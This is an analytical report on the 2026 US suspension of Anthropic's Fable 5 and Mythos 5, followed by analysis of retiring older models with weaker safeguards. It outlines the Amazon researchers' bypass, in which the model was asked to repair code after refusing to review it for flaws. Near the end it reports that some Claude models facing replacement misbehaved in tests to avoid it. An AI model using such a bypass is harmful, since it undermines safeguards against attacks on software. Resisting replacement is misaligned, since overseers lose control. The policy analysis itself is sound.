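Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to vetted organisations, which use it to find and repair flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. About 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Nvidia, had access to Mythos by early June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

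Anthropic had restricted the first Mythos model in April because it could find unknown security flaws and combine them into working attacks without human help. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company considered no existing safeguards sufficient at the time, yet released a public version less than three months later. Officials therefore had reason to doubt the safeguards before anyone reported a jailbreak. Anthropic answered that the safeguards had improved and that it had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch.

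Fable 5's classifiers block requests about hacking and some areas of biology, and Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. For example, a request to look for security flaws in a program may come from the program's author or from somebody planning to attack it, so the classifiers block both. A successful jailbreak can therefore unlock only harmless help that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution. At launch, at least 95% of sessions ran without switching to Opus, according to Fortune (2026).

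Early outside tests suggested that the safeguards were stronger than before. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, found that 130 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, where the suspension ended testing early. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after launch and that Anthropic disputed the claim.

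The government knew about the release in advance. A source close to Anthropic told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the company had notified officials several times and that they had not objected. Anthropic said it had explicit approval. The Commerce Department had also tested Fable 5 and found no significant concerns, according to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times report carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

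### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells its models through its cloud service. In the days after launch, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, and she described their method in the company's paper *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and added new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it fixed the code when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

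Anthropic also says that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how a flaw could be exploited. A script that checks a repair often has to try the flaw, so the same code can serve as a test for a defender and a starting point for an attacker. This is partly why Moussouris could call the behaviour ordinary defensive work while officials called it a jailbreak.

Commerce's letter to Anthropic did not explain the government's concern in detail. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. The administration also feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse the most advanced models. If the bypass had given any subscriber the full abilities of Mythos 5, Anthropic's reason for restricting that model would have applied to Fable 5 as well.

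### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On June 11 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to contact Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks could threaten the financial system. Although the government acted against only one developer, Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

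At 1:15 p.m. on Friday, June 12, officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic asked what the precise concern was, and the deadline passed. At 5:21 p.m. it received the letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, which imposed the export controls on contested legal grounds and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei phoned Lutnick that evening after realising that the models would have to go offline altogether, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

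Willison (2026) published a log of a program that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The program received its last reply just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time and an error message a minute later. Anthropic had therefore complied a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic used the error message to tell users to switch to Opus 4.8, but did not send their requests there automatically. Software that requested Fable 5 by name stopped working until somebody changed it or it switched models by itself.

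### Whether Anthropic had refused to help

David Sacks, who had recently left his post as the administration's AI adviser, wrote the next day that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak and that "Dario refused". A person briefed on Amodei's conversations denied this and said Anthropic was happy to discuss the concerns. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking describing Anthropic's initial position as "this is not a real issue". A source close to the company said Anthropic had never refused to resolve the matter.

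These accounts are compatible if Anthropic was willing to talk but denied that the model needed a repair. Officials may have taken that as a refusal to fix it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, which is different from refusing to fix it.

An administration official complained more broadly that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had acknowledged this risk at launch, arguing that no developer could rule out jailbreaks and that it relied on several layers of protection, including monitoring. It also required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate attacks. A government that wanted a model nobody could jailbreak would have had to object before June 9, and to every other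 developer's models too.

Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Officials then learned that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company that, according to the White House, had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic's side said Anthropic cut off the company's access when asked. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic had also added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved. The paper said the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. The New York Times, however, reported that NSA officials had no part in the June 12 decision.

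This history helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. A flaw in Fable 5's classifiers would not obviously affect Mythos 5, so an order aimed only at the jailbreak could have left it out. Including it makes more sense if officials also wanted control over who received Mythos abroad.

### Anthropic's case against the order

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic said it would comply but disagreed that a narrow potential jailbreak justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That number probably counts people who could have used Fable 5, since the model had been out for only three days. Anthropic's more important objection was that every developer's safeguards have some narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially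 halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. Several US officials told The New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because OpenAI's leading model had the same abilities. Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts asked the government to rescind the order.

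The comparison shows that Amazon's examples were not dangerous in themselves, but it is weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. The researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted, and many models can find such flaws. Officials were worried about models finding flaws that nobody has found yet. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a stronger model asked to repair unfamiliar code will presumably find some that Opus 4.8 would miss. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but weaker models' success on the easy examples does not prove this.

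After finding a flaw, an attacker also still has to build a reliable exploit and often combine it with others, and Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block that work. Moussouris argued that repairing code is the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders, and Kahn (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. The disagreement therefore depends on how much a list of flaws helps an attacker who gets no help exploiting them. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a test of that.

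### Customers, cloud platforms and allied governments

Developers found that automated work had stopped mid-task, and companies hurried to replace Fable 5 with rivals' models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In early testing, the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers more than two months by hand. Anthropic had also promised several groups of subscribers Fable 5 at no extra cost until June 22, and that period ended while the model was offline.

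Other Claude models kept working, so most customers could switch to one if they could change their software. Mythos users were worse off because Opus 4.8 could not do the same security work. The order also created a problem that customers could not solve by changing models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they needed controls to check the nationality of employees who use AI.

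The suspension also covered the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell Fable 5. Amazon was in an odd position because it invests in Anthropic, distributes the model and was the source of the complaint against it. One Amazon engineer told Fortune that colleagues joked that the company had "snitched". A cloud company that tests its suppliers' models may find faults the developer missed, so other developers would be unwise to respond by denying such partners early access.

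Allied governments learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the situation came from relying too much on certain models and that it was never a good idea to have only one option. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. The order strengthened an EU initiative, launched earlier that month, to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who thought Chinese models would make an attractive backup for some uses, but that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to give the administration second thoughts.

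American critics pointed out an inconsistency. Chris McGuire, a technology official under President Biden, called it "absurd" that companies could export AI chips to China while Canadians with US green cards could not use American models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, made a similar point and called the move "baffling".

Supporters of the order pointed to the danger of the technology and to Anthropic's conduct. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the episode proved that the Pentagon was right to stop working with Anthropic. Yann LeCun, the former Meta scientist who had defended Galactica, blamed Amodei for frightening the government. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, agreed that Anthropic had encouraged far-reaching controls, but saw the order as a serious step towards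 politicised, centralised control of AI.

### How access returned

Senior Anthropic engineers reached Washington by Sunday, June 14. According to a US official quoted by Axios, they came to show that the problem was already solved and that only fine-tuning remained. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, and the NSA found the changes insufficient. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many experts believe that no model can have such safeguards.

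Negotiators then moved to more technical questions. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, reviewed the model's behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists. Anthropic made further repairs, and the agency heads approved them one after another. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that the work had led to "significant progress" and allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, but the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

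| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | Public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | Nobody | Nobody |
| June 26 to 30 | Nobody | More than 100 approved US companies and agencies |
| From July 1 | Public on Anthropic's own services, with the cloud platforms to follow | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because officials could vet the roughly one hundred organisations on its access list. They could not do this for the general public, so Fable 5's return depended on the classifiers. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longest, and on July 3 it was still uncertain when organisations in allied countries would regain Mythos.

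Under the conditions Lutnick attached, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed. The conditions do not specify what would count as a sufficiently serious jailbreak, so the same dispute could recur.

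*Deployment Corrections* advises writing the conditions for restoring a model beforehand, but the two sides negotiated the conditions for Fable 5 while customers waited. Nobody has published how much of the suspension went to engineering and how much to approvals. If the engineers arrived with most of a repair, as the US official's account suggests, approvals may have taken much of the time. A test for the classifier agreed beforehand, with a pass mark and a named official to accept the result, would have shortened the approvals.

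### The new classifier and its cost

To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

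The classifier's extra false alarms on ordinary coding requests were hard to avoid, because a programmer who wants a bug fixed and an attacker who wants to find one may type the same words. As an invented example, suppose customers send a million coding requests in a day, and 100 of them come from attackers using the technique. If the classifier stops 99 of those and also flags 1% of the other requests, it diverts nearly 10,000 harmless requests, or about 100 for every attack it blocks. Any filter for a rare abuse of a common request can produce far more false alarms than blocked attacks, even with a low false-alarm rate.

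Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that this had happened, since defenders' daily work is routine coding and debugging. She added that most organisations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos, and warned that other American developers would adopt overly sensitive filters to avoid being singled out. Her criticism is fair for the diverted requests, though Opus 4.8 can still fix many bugs and, by Anthropic's own tests, could find all the flaws in Amazon's report.

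That also makes the repair look strange, because a user who triggers the classifier gets an answer from a model that could find the same flaws. The classifier can still be useful if the technique would have worked on harder code, where Fable 5 is stronger than Opus 4.8. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave no such advantage, the classifier mainly satisfied the government.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also criticised the filter for leaving the ability in the model and doing nothing about techniques nobody has found yet. This is true of classifiers in general, but retraining the model to lose the ability would have hurt defenders far more. Anthropic expects new jailbreaks. It opened a programme for researchers to report them and set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

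CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the US official's account that CAISI had found the first repairs insufficient, unless the safeguards were strong overall despite a specific gap. CAISI's detailed results would help settle the question.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards; tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks; provide staff and computing power for joint research; and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic said these commitments partly continued nearly two years of cooperation on testing, so only some can count as results of the suspension.

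### What the suspension achieved

The public evidence suggests that the bypass was minor, and if so, the suspension prevented very little. An attacker who lost Fable 5 could get the same help from GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, and nobody has reported an attack that used the technique. Anthropic did not report in its June 30 account whether anyone outside Amazon had used the technique, although it was keeping Fable 5 data that might have shown this. The disadvantages of the suspension were much clearer. Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days, more than five times as long as it had been available, and Mythos users went at least two weeks without a tool for repairing critical systems.

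The government's response also made the jailbreak much more discoverable under Anthropic's proposed severity criteria. On June 11 only Amazon, Anthropic and a few others knew about it. By June 15 Kahn had reported its wording in a headline about the shutdown, and anybody could have tried it if Fable 5 had still been running. Anthropic therefore had a better reason to install the classifier at the end of June than at the beginning.

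The case for the order is stronger given what officials knew on June 12. Anthropic had described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for the public, Amazon had reported that the public version's safeguards had failed, and the government could not immediately tell how much the failure exposed. A short suspension while CAISI ran tests would have been defensible on those facts. An official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but the government has not published them, and it kept Fable 5 offline long after experts had time to examine Amazon's examples.

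Anthropic could probably have offered a narrower measure that first afternoon. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so the company could have widened the block to cover all requests to repair or test code for security flaws while it trained a better classifier. This would have annoyed programmers for a few days and left the model running for everyone else. Officials may not have accepted, since Lutnick wanted the models offline.

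The suspension showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours and restore it within a day of receiving permission. Gartner, a research firm, called it the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using, and warned that it probably would not be the last. Customers now have to plan for a withdrawal that their supplier neither wants nor expects. OpenAI joined Anthropic in asking for a settled process to replace case-by-case decisions.

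### Fable 5's safeguards since July

Fable 5 did well in FAR.AI's comparison of jailbreaking costs, which supports Anthropic's claim that the model was well protected by industry standards. FAR.AI's tests may have included the new classifier, so they cannot establish how good the original safeguards were. Anthropic also reported at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Its September safety report on Fable 5.1 recorded no critical jailbreak.

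Anthropic has since loosened some of the safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, describes changes that cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The changes let users ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Anthropic had said at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that it would refine them in use. It did not need to take the model offline to make this change.

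## Retiring older models with weaker safeguards

When Anthropic's classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. Toohey (2026), in *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*, called this a "downgrade switch" because Opus 4.8 is the weaker model. Anthropic treats Opus 4.8 as safer for dangerous subjects because it can do less. But outside testers got more known jailbreaks to work on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5, which supports retiring older models because they are easier to misuse.

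### The argument for retirement

Developers study how people attack each model and build better defences for the next one, so safeguards improve with every generation. The older models stay on sale because customers have built software on them. Someone who wants help with an attack will pick whichever model is easiest to get past, so better safeguards on the newest model make no difference to them. The developer should therefore withdraw the older models, so that attackers have to face the developer's best defences.

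FAR.AI applied the same reasoning to the whole industry in the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model".

The argument also assumes that the old model is capable enough to be worth misusing and that the people who lose access to it won't find an equally useful substitute. Both assumptions are less certain than the claim that safeguards improve.

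### Safeguards from one generation to the next

The best evidence that safeguards have improved is in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, gave the times as about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. Davies's team was looking for universal jailbreaks, which reliably extract accurate, harmful help over many exchanges. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described "huge strides" but acknowledged that every system the institute tested was still vulnerable.

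The comparison probably exaggerates how much better the later model's defences were. Davies's team broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public, but needed hours to break the later one. Known attacks on a model accumulate as it ages, so part of the gap between an old model and a new one reflects how long people have been attacking each. 0DIN's count of jailbreaks that worked on successive Claude models has the same weakness, because its testers used techniques they already knew. The newest model's lead may shrink as attackers adapt. Still, the reason an old model is easy to break matters little to someone deciding what to do with it today.

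The institute noticed that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. In a competition the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, scores on a capability benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attack. Davies attributes most of the progress in safeguards to companies that invested in classifiers and additional training.

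Safeguards can differ as much between companies as between model generations. When Davies's team attacked the latest models from several developers, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. An older model from a company that invested heavily in safeguards may therefore be harder to misuse than a competitor's newest one, so age is a poor substitute for testing. FAR.AI launched its leaderboard together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, consisting of defences that at least some developers already use. A developer could apply such a minimum to every model it sells and retire only those that cannot meet it.

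The improvement is also uneven across subjects. Davies's team took about five hours to get help with biological misuse from one model, but only about 10 minutes to get other harmful material from it. Replacing an old model with that one might make it much harder to get help with a biological weapon but hardly any harder to get other harmful material.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than other recent ones to exceed the limits its user has set. It is also more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. But without the safeguards Anthropic adds for customers, Opus 5.5 was the worst of the tested models at refusing malicious security requests, so much of its protection must come from classifiers and monitoring. This weakens the case for retiring older models, because developers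 can add classifiers to them too.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the models still on sale

How long an older model stays available depends on where customers get it. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic says it regularly retires older models as "safer and more capable" ones launch. It first labels a model "legacy", meaning the model will get no more updates. It may then call the model "deprecated" and set a retirement date, after which requests fail. These dates apply only where Anthropic runs the service. Amazon sets its own schedule for Bedrock, and Google sets its own for the version of Claude it manages, so a customer may still be able to use a model there after Anthropic has retired it.

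OpenAI removes models from ChatGPT much faster than from its API. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, about four months after its release, but developers could still use it through the API. Someone looking for an older model with weaker safeguards would probably find one more easily through an API than in a chatbot.

In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 became an example of an older model with weaker safeguards. Scott's *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* summarised reporting, originally from TechCrunch, that the model produced explicit content in 10 out of 10 direct requests with no jailbreak, although Anthropic's rules forbid it. A researcher got further by spreading requests over several messages, reported this through Anthropic's reward programme for such reports, and received only automated replies. Opus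 4.6 remained available, including through Microsoft and Amazon, and handled about 1.17 million API requests on one day that month.

Ten requests are enough to show that this was not a fluke. If the model complied less than 74% of the time, it would have had less than a 5% chance of complying with all ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.049). But the result applies only to requests like those the testers made. Scott implies that the newest Claude models have been fixed but gives no scores for them, so the test cannot show how much safer customers would be after switching to them. It also provides little evidence about requests involving weapons or hacking, where developers have invested more in safeguards.

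Retiring Opus 4.6 would have been a drastic remedy for this fault. It would have forced changes to software that sent more than a million requests a day, mainly to block text that people can easily get elsewhere. A classifier for explicit content would have been far less disruptive. The more serious criticism is that a researcher reported the problem and apparently could not get a person at Anthropic to respond. Customers also had reason to complain, since a business that relied on Anthropic's published rules would have expected the model to refuse.

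Anthropic kept the model on sale through the autumn. On November 7, Dubach (2026) noted in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model had legacy status but was still available, and that Anthropic would not retire it before February 5, 2027, a year after its launch.

### When retirement reduces harm

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers get past an old model's safeguards in 60% of attempts and past the new model's in 5%. The developer retires the old model, and every attacker makes one attempt on the new one instead. Attempts now succeed one-twelfth as often, so retirement reduces expected harm only if a successful misuse of the new model does less than 12 times as much damage as a successful misuse of the old one.

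If a successful misuse of the new model does more than 12 times the damage of one on the old model, an attacker who wants to do the most harm should already be using the new model, so retiring the old one would not affect them. Retirement would make things worse only by moving people to the new model who had chosen the old one because it was easier to fool.

Whether *k* is likely to exceed 12 depends on the kind of harm. An old model can write a convincing fraudulent email or an abusive message about as well as a new one, so *k* is close to 1 and retirement looks worthwhile. For hacking, *k* could be very large, because a new model may find flaws in well-protected systems that the old one never would. The argument for retirement is therefore stronger for everyday harms than for the catastrophic ones that developers' safety frameworks mostly address.

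The table gives the break-even value of *k* when one assumption changes. Retirement reduces harm only if *k* is lower than this value.

| Assumption | Break-even value of *k* |
|---|---|
| Each attacker tries once and moves to the new model | 12 |
| Each attacker makes 10 independent attempts | 2.5 |
| Each attacker makes 50 independent attempts | 1.1 |
| Half the attackers move to an unprotected model as capable as the old one | 4 |
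| At least 60% of the attackers move to such a model | None, since retirement never helps |
| The alternative to retirement is a classifier that cuts the old model's rate to 6% | 1.2 |

Retiring the old model helps much less against attackers who keep trying. After ten attempts, an attacker is almost certain to have succeeded with the old model, but also has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of having succeeded with the new one. The new model's low success rate per attempt helps much more if the developer notices repeated failures and closes the account before an attempt succeeds.

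Retiring a model also does less to stop attackers if they can soon get a comparable one elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Once a hosted model is over about seven months old, a skilled attacker can probably download one that is roughly as capable and remove its safeguards. Retiring the hosted model would then mainly hinder people who lack the skill or patience to do that, though they may be the majority.

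### New filters for old models, and access for researchers

A developer worried about an old model can put its newest classifier in front of it. A classifier that reads only requests and answers depends little on which model it protects. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity are harder to reuse because each model represents things differently, so engineers would have to retrain them. In the invented example, a classifier that stops nine out of ten otherwise successful attacks cuts the old model's attack success rate from 60% to 6%. Keeping the old model then does less harm than moving its attackers to the new one if *k* is more than 1.2.

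The extra work is a good reason to limit how many old models stay on sale. Anthropic says in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number it serves. When somebody publishes a new jailbreak, a developer with six models on sale should test all six, and may have to adjust a filter for each. A developer that will not do that work for an old model should retire it, even if nobody has reported any harm. This seems a better argument than the one based on attackers' choices, because it doesn't depend on guessing where attackers would go next.

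Researchers have the clearest need for old models, because they must run them to check earlier results or to find out whether newer models are safer. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, which was possible only because OpenAI had kept GPT-4o in its API. But researchers do not need a model to be public, so a developer could retire it for general use and give vetted researchers access on request.

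Ordinary users who lose an old model may switch to a worse one. In June 2026, some companies replaced Fable 5 with cheaper Chinese models after it was suddenly suspended. When a retirement is planned, by contrast, the developer can improve the replacement first and give people time to try it. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o only on its second attempt to retire it.

### GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). When GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period. Users protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o again on February 13, along with several other old models. Business and education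 customers kept it until April 3 in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks.

OpenAI (2026) gave three reasons for retiring GPT-4o. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Newer models had the warmth and creative ability that GPT-4o's users had missed, with settings to adjust them. And retiring old models would let the company concentrate on the ones most people used. OpenAI did not mention safety as a reason.

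The 0.1% usage figure is weaker evidence of low demand than it seems. For every 100 million users, 0.1% is 100,000 people. OpenAI had also restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so if the figure is a share of all users, most of the people it covers could not have chosen the model. If one in twenty users paid, for example, the same number of people would be 2% of those who could choose it. The figure also counts only people who chose GPT-4o on a given day, which leaves out most of those who used it once or twice a week.

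Circumstantial evidence suggests that safety mattered too. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits blaming ChatGPT for suicides or mental health crises followed in November. OpenAI had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Wu also records that on November 6 a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts on X as "roon", called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped that it would die soon. That was one employee's opinion, and the post later disappeared.

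GPT-4o's continued availability in the API is weaker evidence against a safety motive than OpenAI's announcement suggests. The company wrote that nothing was changing in the API for the time being. But on February 17, four days after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it also withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest, the API's copy of the version that ChatGPT used. Developers kept access to fixed versions of GPT-4o, the most recent from November 2024, so they could still build a companion chatbot on GPT-4o, but not on the version that ChatGPT's users had known.

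OpenAI had already tried routing some conversations away from GPT-4o. From September 2025, ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, regardless of which model the user had selected. If this worked well, it had already removed GPT-4o from many of the conversations where it was most likely to do harm, so retirement added less protection than it would have in August. If it missed many of those conversations, retirement was a more reliable remedy. OpenAI had the data to compare routing with retirement, and publishing the comparison would have helped other developers decide what to do with their own old models.

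### Whether the newer models were safer

Many users said the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this with 14 scripted conversations, each ten messages long, about subjects such as grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. They ran each script five times on GPT-4o, on o4-mini and on GPT-5-mini, a smaller model of the GPT-5 generation. Another AI system scored the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10 on six measures.

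Empathy scores were almost identical, averaging between 8.73 and 8.83. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis, scoring 9.20 against GPT-4o's 8.41. The gap was much larger in the conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average fell to 3.6 in the second and third messages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. But GPT-4o was better at avoiding unsafe advice, scoring 9.70 against 9.28. When the scripted user had panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 on this measure and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

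The newer model was probably safer for somebody at risk of suicide, and missing a crisis is usually the worse mistake. Somebody asking whether to stop taking a medicine might have been better off with GPT-4o. The study is small, and its scripted users could not react to the models' replies. The scoring system belongs to a company the first author founded, and nobody has yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians.

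The timing of the two removals may matter more than these differences. In August 2025, OpenAI moved people from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which it said gave fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies. OpenAI's standard launch tests covered suicide and self-harm, but not yet emotional reliance or signs of delusion and mania, and its default model remained weak in those areas until October. The protests that brought GPT-4o back may therefore have kept some vulnerable users on a riskier model for another six months, but the August version of GPT-5 still had serious faults. A developer that retires a model for safety should first test the replacement for the fault that makes the old one dangerous.

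### The protests, and what users did next

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o that 6,270 accounts published on X between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting rose quickly after the January announcement and peaked around the removal. The posts were in 38 languages, but the average account wrote about ten of them, so a fairly small and committed group did much of the protesting. Most people who lost GPT-4o may have minded less or not wanted to post about it.

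Among protesters' posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the same protests, takes its title from one user's plea. Another user had given ChatGPT a persona called Rui and wrote that "he's not Rui" without GPT-4o. Retiring a model can hurt users who are attached to it, but their attachment may also be a reason to retire it, since the lawsuits and OpenAI's own research both raised concerns about people who relied on the chatbot too much.

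The protesters often wanted more than access to the model. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or accept responsibility, 42% asked it to keep or restore the model, and 21% opposed measures such as switching models during a conversation. A developer that keeps an old model and adds new safeguards can therefore expect complaints too, though perhaps fewer.

Evidence on what these users did next is thin. OpenAI reported before the removal that most use had already shifted to GPT-5.2. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, such as another company's chatbot or GPT-4o through the API. Few people may have left, or those who left may have had no reason to keep posting under a hashtag about saving the model. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini and has only partly checked the results, so the smaller percentages are uncertain. Public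 data therefore cannot yet show whether the retirement moved vulnerable people to a safer chatbot, a worse one or none at all.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it about its development and use, record any preferences it expresses about future models, and write a report to store with the weights. The company did not promise to act on those preferences.

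Anthropic gave four reasons for wanting to soften the effects of retirement. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable. Researchers can still learn from old models. Models might also have interests that retirement affects, which Anthropic calls its most speculative reason. Finally, in tests, some Claude models facing replacement misbehaved to avoid it. Because of this danger, *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) objects to the way developers retire models.

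The main safety advantage of keeping the weights is that the developer can undo a mistaken retirement. If the replacement turned out to be more dangerous, Anthropic could bring the old model back. Investigators could also run the old model to find out how it had contributed to an incident discovered years later. Storage is cheap compared with serving customers, and Anthropic called the promise a "small and low-cost first step". The weights could still be stolen, but a stored copy that no customer uses should be easier to protect than one running on thousands of machines.

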